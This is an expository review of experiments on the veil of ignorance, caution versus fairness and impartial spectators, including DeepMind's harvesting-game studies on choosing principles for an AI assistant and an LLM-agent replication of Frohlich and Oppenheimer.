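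A risk-neutral person who cares only about their own pay transfers nothing. A person with logarithmic utility transfers €6, which leaves €6 and €3. Maximin requires a transfer of €8, which gives both people €4 and cuts expected pay by a third. Without the loss on transfers, every cautious person would have split the money equally, and the experiment could not have separated caution from fairness.

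| | Known dictator | Veil, with a second person | Same gamble, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average transfer, everyone | 1.61 | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Average transfer, men | 0.76 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Average transfer, women | 2.37 | 5.00 | 3.69 |
| Share choosing €4 each, men | – | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Share choosing €4 each, women | – | 25.0% | 5.1% |

The veil more than doubled the average transfer, but students transferred almost as much when they were only insuring themselves. Caution can therefore account for most of what they transferred behind the veil. Adding a second person raised the average transfer by about 0.4 units. That difference is significant in a comparison of each student's own two choices, but not in a comparison of the two sets of choices as wholes.

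This small average combines opposite reactions. With another person's money at stake, 35% of students transferred more than they did alone, 21% transferred less and 44% did not change. Those who transferred less may have wanted to avoid wasting money that somebody would otherwise receive. Of the 17 students who followed maximin by splitting the money equally behind the veil, 14 did not split it equally when alone, so extreme caution was not the reason for most of them.

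Hörisch concluded that fairness matters to women behind the veil but not to men. The evidence for a sex difference is weaker than this suggests, because only 40 women played the veiled version and the test of whether they reacted more strongly than men just missed significance (p = 0.053). The published article's abstract refers only to "many subjects". In *Is the Veil of Ignorance Only a Concept About Risk in Loss Contexts?*, other researchers adapted the design to losses. Including a second person made choices more equal on average, and this time men's choices differed too.

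Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, made a similar comparison but reached a different conclusion. They fitted an equation that weighs a person's average payoff against the spread of payoffs, and found that risk aversion was enough to explain the choices people made behind the veil. Together, these experiments suggest that risk aversion mostly explains people's choices when the odds are even and the sums small, and that a minority also care about how the other person fares.

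These two-person games cannot show whether people dislike inequality itself or care about whoever has least. With two equally likely payoffs, the lower one is always one standard deviation below the average, so for a given average, reducing the spread is the same as raising the minimum. *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?* separates the two motives with a task in which participants divided resources among other people. They chose something other than the largest total in 73% of choices, and a model based on the minimum predicted their decisions better than one based on the spread.

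### Attention to the worst outcome

Caution and fairness may also have a common psychological basis. Kameda and colleagues (2016), whose work Ogaki (2022) discusses in *Economics of the community mechanism*, asked people to distribute rewards among others, with nothing to gain themselves, and to choose gambles for themselves. People who favoured the worst-off when dividing rewards tended to choose safer gambles, while those who favoured the largest total tended to take more risk.

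The researchers also tracked which numbers people looked at. In both tasks, participants focused most on the worst possible outcome, including those who later chose the largest total. This focus correlated with activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that neuroscientists associate with taking another person's perspective.

Kameda's participants had no stake in the rewards they divided among other people, so fear of getting the smallest share cannot directly explain those choices. A habit of looking at the worst outcome first could explain choices in both tasks. But people looked at that outcome whatever they chose, so attention alone does not determine how much weight they give it.

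In *Human pursuance of equality hinges on mental processes…*, Takesue, Miyauchi and colleagues (2017) looked for a shared process in decisions about redistribution. Participants in a brain scanner voted as members of an imaginary society with high, middle and low income classes. They could choose no redistribution, some redistribution or complete equality, and a quarter of any transferred income was lost. In some rounds participants knew their class, and in others they had an equal chance of being in each.

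Participants mostly voted in their own interest when they knew their class. Those in the high class voted against any redistribution in 81% of rounds, and those in the low class voted for complete equality in 90%. Behind the veil, only 28% of votes were for complete equality, although three quarters of participants voted for it at least once. Complete equality was the maximin choice in this game, so here, too, the veil did not produce a majority for maximin.

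The researchers subtracted the brain activity associated with choosing a lottery to isolate activity specific to redistribution. Two regions, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the caudate nucleus, were more active when participants voted for equality behind the veil, and also when participants who knew their class voted against their own interest. Activity in both regions was associated with signs that a participant preferred to agree with the other players, and caudate activity during votes for equality was stronger in people who later earned less than their partners. Takesue and colleagues suggest that people support equality by imagining themselves both in other people's positions and in their own possible futures.

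The evidence for this suggestion is indirect. The anterior cingulate also tends to become active when people face a conflict or depart from their usual choice, and votes for equality behind the veil and votes against one's own interest were both unusual in this game. The measure of accord came from changes in how much participants said they liked their partners, and only 19 cases showed the pattern the researchers interpreted as a wish for accord. Participants' incomes were still unknown when they voted, so the idea that the caudate activity reflected an expectation of earning less is a guess about what they were thinking.

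### Talk, background and unknown odds

Takesue's and Schildberg-Hörisch's experiments included people who knew their position, so they can show what the veil changed. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's had no such comparison, so their students might have chosen a floor constraint without a veil, simply because they approved of a welfare state that still let people get rich. The transcripts make this quite plausible, because students argued about nutrition, crime and the incentive to work, although in the basic version nobody worked and incomes were fixed in advance.

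Discussion may also have affected the result, since a group that has to be unanimous may drift towards a compromise. Frohlich and Oppenheimer scored each student's rankings from 0 for last place to 30 for first. Just before the group decision, the floor constraint already had a mean score of 24.2, compared with 16.4 for maximising average income. Afterwards, the floor constraint's score rose to 26.0, and the number of students who ranked maximising average income first fell from 105 to 77. The students therefore mostly favoured a floor before they talked, and the discussion made that preference unanimous.

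The veil hid students' income in the experiment but not their prospects outside it. In the 1987 study, students whose parents paid more of their college costs gave the floor constraint slightly less support, and students who relied more on loans gave it slightly more. Both results would be expected if self-interest still had some influence behind the veil. But the effect was small. In the full series, the best set of background factors explained only about 3% of the differences in students' initial support for the floor constraint.

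Telling participants the odds is a more serious obstacle to testing Rawls. Schildberg-Hörisch's students knew that they had an even chance of each role, whereas Rawls's parties have no idea how likely they are to be poor. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* attributes the parties' caution partly to pessimism and to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds distinct from risk aversion. Both can have little effect on choices when an experiment states the odds.

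Frohlich and Oppenheimer's earned-income version came closer to a veil of ignorance because students could not work out their chances of being poor. Before choosing a principle, they learned that they would later earn money at a task, but not whether it would require arithmetic, strength or a good vocabulary. The task turned out to be correcting spelling mistakes in the dense prose of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Fifteen of these 18 groups chose a floor constraint, three of them along with a range constraint, and none chose maximin.

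Not knowing the odds was therefore not enough to make the students choose Rawls's principle, at least with these options. The booklet for this version began by explaining that income depends partly on genetic and social accidents. If anything, this should have encouraged redistribution, and it may be why no group chose the highest average. But the students risked only going home with less money, whereas Rawls's argument for maximin relies on the danger of a life that nobody could willingly endure.

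## Choosing a rule for an AI assistant without knowing one's position

An AI system that cannot help everyone at once needs a rule for whom to help, much as a society needs a rule for dividing income. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) suggests choosing such rules from behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel argues that even if developers discovered the true moral theory, they could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose their values on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore looks for a fair procedure that people can accept without first agreeing about morality.

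Gabriel considers two procedures besides the veil. One is to build on human rights, which people from many traditions already accept for their own reasons. Support is weaker, though, for rights to goods such as health care than for rights not to be harmed. The other is to combine everyone's views by voting or a similar method. But people's preferences are often inconsistent, and every method of combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable.

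Gabriel's veil would hide people's moral beliefs as well as their social position. He expects that people behind it would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to leave room for human control. They might also favour rules that help the worst-off. A strong version of such a rule would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people before it could count as aligned with human values.

### Principles or verdicts on single cases

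Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, give two reasons for choosing principles for an AI system rather than training it to imitate people's verdicts on many separate cases. The public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a huge set of verdicts. A principle can also combine several values into one workable scheme, whereas separate verdicts may conflict.

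*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives reason to doubt the second advantage. Written principles conflict too, and whoever compares two AI answers still has to decide which principle matters more. For example, an assistant meant to help the most disadvantaged may have to find out about people's health or debts, which conflicts with a principle of respecting privacy.

Gabriel also warns against learning values from people's existing choices, because people can be wrong. The same warning applies to principles people choose in an experiment, unless the procedure makes their choices better than ordinary opinion, so it matters a good deal how the veil affects those choices.

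### The harvesting game

Weidinger, Gabriel and their colleagues at DeepMind recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields. The researchers randomly assigned the fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. Participants earned a bonus for every tree harvested in their own field, including any harvested by an AI assistant.

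The researchers told each participant that they had been picked to choose the assistant's rule, and that the others would never find out who had chosen. There were two rules:

- Collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged" when the round begins (the prioritarian principle)
- "Collect as many trees as possible" (the maximising principle)

The control group learned their field before choosing a rule, and the veil group learned theirs afterwards. Everyone had already taken the same comprehension test, so excluding people based on it could not create differences between the groups, as exclusions might have done in the ventilator studies.

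The other three players were computer programs, though only one of the five studies told participants so. The researchers also departed from the pay they had described, giving everyone the maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50 whatever they had chosen, to avoid penalising generosity. Participants learned this only at the end, so they had a reason to take the choice seriously, but the sums were small.

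Suppose, for example, that the four fields yield 4, 10, 20 and 26 trees without help. The assistant has time to work in two of them, and can add 5 trees to a sparse field or 10 to a dense one.

| Rule | Harvests | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the most disadvantaged | 9, 15, 20, 26 | 17.5 | 9 |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 4, 10, 30, 36 | 20 | 4 |
| Help the poorest field, then the richest | 9, 10, 20, 36 | 18.75 | 9 |
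| Spend equal time in every field | 6.5, 12.5, 25, 31 | 18.75 | 6.5 |

Participants could choose only between the first two rules. For someone equally likely to get each field, the maximising principle offers the higher expected bonus. Attitude to risk matters here, unlike in the footbridge case. A participant who picks the prioritarian principle behind the veil gives up some expected pay, so they must be cautious, concerned about the other players or influenced by something else in the task.

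### What people chose

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If half the control group chose the prioritarian principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of the veil group chose it, and 9.3 would mean 90%. These percentages are only a guide, because the researchers' model also accounted for the fields that control participants had.

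| Study | People analysed | Version | Choosing the prioritarian principle | Keeping a choice that no longer pays | Mentioning fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time video game | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants told that the others are bots | 4.5 | not significant | not significant |
| 5 | 196 | Rules called "A" and "B" | not significant | not significant | 2.4 |

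The last three columns give the veil group's odds relative to the control group's. In the first four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the prioritarian principle. The first result is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. Studies 2 and 3 are better guides to the size of the effect because they were much larger and preregistered.

In study 3, participants learned the rules from short videos of the assistant working rather than from bar charts of the harvests. They then moved a figure around a field for 60 seconds while the assistant worked alongside them. The effect was about the same as in study 2, so it does not depend on seeing the distribution in a chart.

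Removing self-interest cannot fully explain why most people behind the veil chose the prioritarian principle, which helps the disadvantaged. If everyone in the control group had chosen selfishly, those in the two sparser fields would have picked the prioritarian principle and those in the two denser fields the maximising one, splitting the group about evenly. Removing these opposing interests would not necessarily favour either principle.

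Concern for the other players is a less complete explanation in Study 4, where participants knew that the others were bots, which gain nothing from a better harvest. Those behind the veil still chose the prioritarian principle more often than the control group (p = 0.049). Some may have wanted to insure themselves against getting a sparse field, just as most of Schildberg-Hörisch's students seem to have insured themselves against a bad outcome when they gambled alone. Others may have applied a familiar idea of fairness without asking who would benefit.

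### When the rules had neutral names

In study 5, participants saw the same bar charts as in study 1, but the rules were called "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.21). Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle expressed in words before they reason about it morally.

The original wording may also have favoured one answer. The prioritarian rule mentions players who are "most disadvantaged", while the maximising rule mentions only trees. Describing the rules as "work in the least productive fields" and "help the group harvest the most" might make the maximising rule more attractive. Both groups read the same wording, so wording alone cannot explain the difference between them. But it could have had more influence behind the veil, where participants didn't know which rule would pay them more.

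Study 5 had only 196 usable participants, too few to prove that the wording was responsible. The wide confidence intervals in the other small studies suggest that it could easily have missed an effect as large as study 2's. A larger experiment could compare the original names, neutral names and names that make the maximising rule sound more appealing.

Two accounts for the general public omit the fact that the veil's effect was not significant in the fifth study. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, write that the preference for helping the disadvantaged appeared consistently in all five versions of the game. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, likewise describes the veil's effect as consistent across all five studies.

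### Keeping a choice that no longer pays

Rawls thought people should still be able to endorse their principles after the veil lifts. To test this, the researchers gave each participant a new field after the harvest and asked which rule they would choose for another round. They were most interested in participants whose first choice had brought them help but would not in the new field.

In study 2, people who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil were much more likely to stand by it.

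| First choice | New field | Kept it, veil group | Kept it, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian principle | Dense | 66% | 30% |
| Maximising principle | Sparse | 29% | 33% |

People who had chosen the maximising principle mostly abandoned it when they ended up in a sparse field, whether or not they had chosen it behind a veil. This fits Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment.

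The comparison between the groups has a flaw that random assignment does not fix, because the researchers selected people partly by what they had chosen. Suppose that in both groups, 40 of every 100 people always want to help the worst-off, and the other 60 want whatever pays them best. In the control group, all 100 would choose the prioritarian principle if they had sparse fields, and 40 (40%) would keep it after moving to dense ones. Behind the veil, suppose half of the self-interested people choose the prioritarian principle as insurance. Then 70 people choose it, and the 40 who want to help the worst-off keep it when they get dense fields, which is 57%. The share who keep the principle is 17 points higher than in the control group, although the veil has changed nobody's values.

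In study 2, only 96 of the 262 people who had a selfish reason to change their minds came from the veil group, which suggests that this kind of selection occurred. One would expect this imbalance if many control participants had first chosen the rule that favoured their own field, since only people who had benefited from their first choice could then lose by keeping it.

The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping an unprofitable rule. Even so, the prioritarian choices people made behind the veil predicted their later support better than the choices people made when they knew their field. That is useful to anyone collecting principles, even if the veil only filters out self-interested choices and doesn't strengthen anyone's commitment.

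### How much of the choice does fairness explain?

After the round, participants wrote down why they had chosen their rule. Raters who did not know each participant's group recorded whether the explanation mentioned fairness or equality. In every study except the one with openly declared bots, people behind the veil mentioned these ideas significantly more often than the control group did.

Weidinger and colleagues compared how well different factors predicted choices behind the veil. In study 1, mentioning fairness had an R² of 51.2%, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk and 2.5% or less for political orientation. They conclude that fairness influences these choices more than risk does.

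The 51.2% figure is Nagelkerke's R², which measures how much a factor improves a model of yes-or-no choices on a scale from 0 to 100%, and is not strictly a share of variance. The comparison is also uneven, because the risk questionnaire asked about general attitudes, while the fairness measure came from people's explanations of the same choice it was supposed to predict. Someone who has just chosen to help "the most disadvantaged" can easily call that fair, whatever their original motive. Participants had also seen the result of the round before they explained their choice, which may have influenced their explanation.

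One participant, who had not known which field they would get, wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". This may be a sincere concern for fairness, but "might as well" suggests that the participant turned to fairness only because self-interest hadn't settled the choice. The remark could also be a respectable way of describing a wish to protect oneself against getting a bad field.

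People's willingness to keep a rule that no longer benefits them is better evidence that they cared about fairness. Among people behind the veil who had a selfish reason to switch, those who had mentioned fairness were more likely to keep their choice, with odds ratios of 7.6, 4.8 and 3.3 in the first three studies. The first ratio is based on only 27 people. Caution alone would not explain the pattern, because people who know they have a dense field no longer need protection against getting a sparse one. However, people may also have wanted to be consistent with the explanation they had just written.

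In Study 5, with neutral names, the veil still made people mention fairness more often but did not significantly change which rule they picked. If the veil changes choices mainly by making people think about fairness, one would expect their choices to shift too, although the study was too small to rule out such a shift.

### Rules that were not on offer

The result supports the prioritarian principle over only one alternative. In the hypothetical harvests, helping the poorest field and then the richest gives the same minimum as the prioritarian principle but a higher average. A floor constraint of 9 trees would select this third rule, and most of the student groups who discussed income distributions preferred this kind of constraint. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed rules, as well as equal help for everyone.

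Equal help does well by another standard that some researchers have proposed for AI. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should approximate the agreements that people would reach through fair bargaining. They suggest measuring such an agreement by multiplying together everyone's gains over what they would have had without it:

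$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

If one person gains nothing, the product of everyone's gains is zero. If each tree counts as one unit of utility, both rules in the experiment score zero in the hypothetical example, because each leaves two people without help. Equal time gives gains of 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 5, with a product of 156.25. Unlike a bargainer, who would reject a deal that brought them no benefit, a chooser behind the veil may accept a rule that turns out to give them nothing.

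Levine and colleagues also mention that an AI system could itself model a choice behind a veil of ignorance, as one of several shortcuts to a fair agreement. The system would then have to decide when this shortcut is accurate enough to use. The harvesting studies do not help with that decision because they tested how people choose a rule, not how well a system applies one.

### From four fields to real AI systems

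The assistant's role in the game did not require an AI. Weidinger and colleagues did not compare it with a human helper or a government subsidy, so the experiment may show how people like to distribute help in general rather than what they want from AI. They also ask whether answers would change if one player owned the assistant or if it were more capable.

Participants were also told who counted as disadvantaged. Outside the game, an assistant that helps the worst-off of its four users might be helping someone rich. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Rawls's principles where AI affects society's main institutions, such as courts, welfare services and access to credit. Those systems can profoundly affect people's chances in life, so they are much closer to Rawls's concerns than a £1.50 bonus is. Gabriel adds that their operators should be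 able to justify them publicly to citizens with different moral beliefs.

*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* makes a similar recommendation, based on Rawls's theory rather than an experiment, that any inequalities AI affects should most benefit the least advantaged. Weidinger and colleagues accept that an experiment cannot prove this principle right, but one can test whether people would choose it and continue to support it. The researchers' evidence on this comes from one country, and they told Dolan that they would like to see the experiment repeated in other regions and with other uses of AI.

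Even a result that held worldwide would not give developers authority to impose it. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call their work a proof of concept and say that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Steingrüber and Baum question how far democratic methods can provide that authority. One common argument for these methods is that the people an AI system affects know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that defenders of this argument must still show that people would fare better than if experts chose, since voters sometimes seem to act against their own interests.

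This argument for consulting the public fits awkwardly with a veil, which asks people to set aside some of what they know about their own situation. Someone who depends on disability benefits may know better than anyone how an automated welfare system could fail them. People could share such knowledge by describing their circumstances to one another before they choose a rule from behind the veil. Steingrüber and Baum favour exploring approaches that combine public participation with expert judgment.

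In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiment with groups of AI agents built on language models. Like the students in the original experiment, the agents favoured a floor constraint, but they agreed on it even more often. The results also varied significantly with the underlying model and the language of each agent's persona description.

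The agents' agreement is weak evidence that the floor constraint is fair, because the models' training data probably included descriptions of such a well-known experiment. Deck and colleagues also caution against treating a model as a substitute for a person who has lived in a society and can be harmed by its rules. Developers tempted to replace human participants with cheaper simulated ones face a practical risk, because the choice of persona language should be incidental to the moral question but could change the principle the agents select.

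## Judging as an impartial spectator

If three siblings disagree about how to divide their late mother's savings, they could ask a neighbour who will get nothing either way, or one of them could try to judge as that neighbour would. The person deciding could also imagine being each sibling in turn. Researchers and philosophers have used the word "spectator" for all three approaches, but each requires something different of the judge. The neighbour has no self-interest to overcome, while a sibling has to ignore money that is still at stake and may fail without noticing. Imagining each person's position takes sympathy, which Adam Smith wanted in a good judge, but people may sympathise more with some siblings than others.

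Most experiments on spectators recruit real outsiders and pay them a fixed amount. The results show what people think is fair when they have nothing to gain, but not whether an instruction to be neutral works on people who have something to gain.

### Three ways to be impartial about the same money

In *Whose Impartiality?*, Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2013) compared people choosing behind a veil with two kinds of outsider, whom they call detached observers and involved spectators. The details here come from their 2010 working paper, which uses other names for the two outsiders.

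The experiment had 192 students at a German university. Each group had three players, who received a low, a medium and a high starting sum by an arbitrary procedure. The three players and an outsider then each proposed how to divide a further 180 units among the players, and the researchers carried out one proposal chosen at random. Over twelve rounds, the starting sums ranged from equal (40 units each) to unequal (0, 20 and 100).

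The veiled players knew the three starting sums but not which one was theirs. Detached observers received the same fixed amount in every round. Involved spectators received a fixed fee and also drew a low, medium or high starting sum, and they knew which one they had drawn. Their proposals could not change their own pay.

| Person deciding | Own pay depends on the decision | Proposals that left all players equal | Average inequality, compared with detached observers |
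|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled player | Yes | 57% | 45% higher |
| Involved spectator | No | 54% | 68% higher |
| Detached observer | No | 68% | – |

It was always possible to make the players equal. With starting sums of 0, 20 and 100, for example, adding 100, 80 and 0 leaves everyone with 100. This also cost a veiled player nothing on average. If *e*ᵢ is the starting sum in each position and *a*ᵢ the amount added, someone equally likely to be in any position can expect

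$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}(e_i + a_i) = \frac{120 + 180}{3} = 100$$

whatever they propose. A cautious player should therefore make everyone equal, while a gambler could add all 180 units to the highest position for a 1 in 3 chance of ending up with 280. Veiled players who described themselves as willing to take risks did propose more unequal divisions.

The involved spectators had no such reason to gamble, but they favoured players who shared their own position. When they split the money unequally, those with a low starting sum gave the low player about 20 units more than detached observers did. Medium spectators gave the medium player 18 more, and high spectators gave the high player 7 more. The evidence is strongest for the low position. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar effect in an experiment by Cassar and Klein, where people who had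 lost a tournament later redistributed more money to others who lost in similar situations.

Aguiar and colleagues conclude that the detached observer is the most impartial of the three. They argue that because the starting sums were arbitrary, no player deserved to finish with more than another, so an impartial judge should leave the players with equal sums. Detached observers did this most often, and they had no gamble to win and no position to identify with.

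The argument about outcomes assumes that equality was the right answer. Someone could impartially hold that each player had an equal claim to the new money, and give 60 units to each. Players who started with 0, 20 and 100 would then have 60, 80 and 160, which counts in the experiment as a failure to be impartial. The favouritism of the involved spectators is much better evidence of bias, because no plausible principle of justice supports giving people more for sharing the judge's position.

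The evidence that risk attitudes affect only veiled players is also weaker than it looks. In the model of who departed from equality, the coefficient for willingness to take risks was 0.169 for veiled players, 0.141 for involved spectators and 0.114 for detached observers. Only the first is statistically significant, but there were 156 veiled players and only 42 people in each of the other groups. Perhaps people who tolerate risk also tolerate inequality between others, as Kameda's experiment on gambles and rewards suggested. If so, attitudes to risk would still affect the choice when an outsider made it instead of a veiled player.

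### Why another experiment found no difference

In *Whether Modulating the Activity of the Temporalparietal Junction Alters Distribution Decisions*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied whether a weak electric current over a brain region involved in perspective taking changes how people divide income. The comparison group, 26 Chinese students, received a sham treatment in which the current stopped after 30 seconds. They divided money among a high, a middle and a low income class. In some rounds they did not know which class they would join, in others they were "social planners" on a fixed payment, and in the rest they knew they would be in the highest class.

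| Position of the person deciding | To the highest class | To the middle class | To the lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the veil | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Social planner | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| Known member of the highest class | 72% | 16% | 12% |

These percentages come from the average amounts in the paper. Its figures for the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, are higher than those amounts imply, so the amounts are safer to rely on. They show that the veil and the planner's role produced nearly the same division. Real stimulation made people give more to the lowest class when they knew they would be in the highest class, but it made no significant difference in the other two roles.

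The social planner is a detached observer under another name, so the result seems to contradict Aguiar's. Both experiments divided a fixed total, which rules out one explanation, that veiled choosers in one of them were protecting the average. Several other differences could matter:

- Luo's participants each made thirty decisions, ten in each role, in a mixed order. Someone who had settled on a division as a planner could easily repeat it behind the veil. Most of Aguiar's participants kept one role throughout.
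- Luo's three classes started with nothing, so an equal split was the obvious fair answer. Aguiar's participants often had to give the players very different amounts to make them equal, which left more room for disagreement.
- Luo's participants had to keep the classes in order of income, so any departure from equality favoured the highest class.

Luo and colleagues add that some participants may have misunderstood the task, which could have hidden a difference between the two roles. The mixing of roles seems the most likely explanation, but Aguiar's experiment only partly tests it. In two of its eight sessions, students decided both as veiled players and as outsiders. Inequality in those sessions did not differ significantly overall, but that comparison does not test whether the gap between the roles shrank.

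Two older studies found differences in the opposite direction from Aguiar's. According to Aguiar and colleagues, Traub and colleagues found in 2005 that outside "umpires" disliked inequality much less than people who imagined receiving one of the incomes. In a 2009 questionnaire by Amiel and colleagues, detached observers were more willing to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich than were people who imagined living with the consequences. The four comparisons don't establish whether outsiders are generally more egalitarian than people behind a veil.

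### Dividing what other people earned

In the experiments by Aguiar and Luo, nobody had earned the money. Most incomes are partly a reward for work, and spectators respond strongly to whether money was earned. James Konow, an economist, had students in Los Angeles act as spectators and divide the joint earnings of two people who had completed a task. Almås and colleagues report that the students, who knew how much each person had produced, mostly divided the money in proportion to that output.

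With the veil, Rawls sought impartiality by withholding information, because people use what they know about themselves to favour themselves. Konow instead removes the personal stake and supplies more information. His "quasi-spectator", as Aguiar and colleagues explain, is a real third party who knows the morally relevant facts and faces no risk. In his 2009 article on the method, *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Konow argued that informed outsiders can show which parts of a disagreement about fairness come from self-interest.

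A simple model in *Attitudes to inequality* shows why removing the stake helps. Suppose a person divides *X* dollars between themselves and someone else. They think it fair to keep *m*, and *β* measures how much they care about fairness relative to their own income. If dividing the money costs nothing, the amount they keep works out as

$$y = m + \frac{X}{\beta}$$

up to the whole sum. An experimenter who sees only *y* cannot tell a selfish person from one who sincerely believes that they deserve a large share. A spectator has no income to gain, so the last term disappears and the choice reveals *m*. But people can still disagree about *m*.

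Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, used this method with 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians. Each spectator set the final pay of two real online workers, one of whom had provisionally received $6 and the other nothing. The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In the first, a lottery had picked the winner, and in the second, the more productive worker had won. The third also used a lottery, but each $2 taken from the winner gave the other worker only $1.

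| Share of spectators who made the workers equal | Luck | Higher productivity | Luck, with a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.5% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Norway | 78.4% | 35.6% | 76.0% |

Telling spectators that the winner had been more productive cut the share who equalised pay by about 40 percentage points in both countries. Adding a cost to redistribution hardly changed the share who equalised, even though making the workers equal then destroyed a third of the money and left them with $2 each.

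The workers did not know in advance what they would earn, so paying the more productive one more could not have encouraged them to work harder. Most spectators apparently thought the more productive worker deserved more. This is hard to reconcile with Rawls's view that judging as a sympathetic spectator leads to utilitarianism. As Almås and colleagues point out, a utilitarian who thinks each extra dollar matters less to a richer person would divide the $6 equally whether luck or productivity had decided the winner. When sharing was costly, the same utilitarian would weigh the loss against the gain to the poorer worker.

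A self-interested person behind an equal-odds veil would treat luck and productivity alike too. If the chooser transfers *t* dollars, they face an even chance of receiving 6 − *t* or *t*, so the value of the gamble is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(6-t) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(t)$$

where *u* is the value they place on money. How the winner came to have the $6 appears nowhere in the formula. The veil does take account of the cost, because the second outcome becomes *t*/2 when half the transfer disappears. So the veil gives full weight to the consideration that most of these spectators ignored, and none to the one that influenced them most.

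People choosing behind the veil cannot distinguish a lottery winner from a hard worker. Some would count this in the veil's favour. Rawls hid the parties' talents on purpose, and someone who regards talent as another kind of luck may think that spectators reward productivity too readily. Others will think the veil leaves out something essential to justice. This objection applies mainly to choices made behind the veil. In the two-stage design, participants return to the ordinary case before giving their moral judgment, and can then consider who earned what.

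Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment on transfers between students allows a rough comparison of attitudes to the cost of equality, because transfers cost the same and equality again left each person with a third of the original sum. Behind the veil, only 9% of men and 25% of women chose equality, compared with 58% of American spectators and 76% of Norwegian ones. The spectators had fewer options between the extremes, and they were members of the general public rather than students in Mannheim. Those differences might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. People appear much more willing to follow maximin when dividing other people's windfalls than when equality would reduce their own expected earnings.

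### Outsiders disagree too

Spectators often disagree about what is fair, even within one country, which suggests that self-interest is not the main cause of disagreement about fairness. Almås and colleagues estimated how common three views are. Egalitarians divide the money equally whatever its source, meritocrats accept inequality due to productivity but not luck, and people the researchers call libertarians accept both.

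| View | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |

Each spectator made only one decision, so these estimates come from comparing the groups that saw the different versions. They apply to whole populations and do not show that any particular person followed a consistent principle.

The broadest evidence comes from *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in September 2026, but Almås's 2019 registration of the study dates the fieldwork from July 2018 to March 2019.

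Across the world, the source of inequality again mattered much more to spectators than the cost of reducing it. In their earlier account of the same data, Almås and colleagues report that making redistribution costly led spectators to accept significantly more inequality in only about a third of the countries.

The countries differed most over luck. Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. AlphaGalileo reports that most people in China and India were unwilling to redistribute money won by chance. Meritocratic views were more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their prevalence and the logarithm of national income per person.

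One possible reason is that cultures understand luck differently. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that some cultures have no concept of luck and find a purpose in every event. People who think this way may not see a lottery result as just an accident to correct. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes a follow-up in which over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway divided money between children who had completed the same task. Tungodden said that Chinese adults accepted luck-based inequality between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegians accepted practically none between children.

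Spectators from the same country can also differ by profession. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) gave similar decisions to 271 MBA students at Cornell University. On an index from 0 for equal pay to 1 when one worker gets everything, the students' decisions left inequality at 0.43 after a lottery and 0.62 after a performance contest, compared with about 0.36 and 0.56 for the American public.

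The two groups differed more in their response to cost. Making redistribution costly raised the inequality the MBA students chose by 0.20 on the same index, compared with an insignificant 0.01 among the American public in the 2020 study. The MBA students may care more about waste, perhaps because of their training or because of who chooses a business degree. But they each made all three decisions, whereas each spectator in the 2020 study made only one. Seeing both a costly and a free version may have drawn their attention to the cost.

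Because the students made repeated decisions, Preuss and colleagues could see who followed one of the three standard views, and about 44% did not. Many of these students gave a lottery winner more than the loser, but less than they gave someone who had won through performance. The standard views leave out this intermediate position, which treats luck as a weak claim to money.

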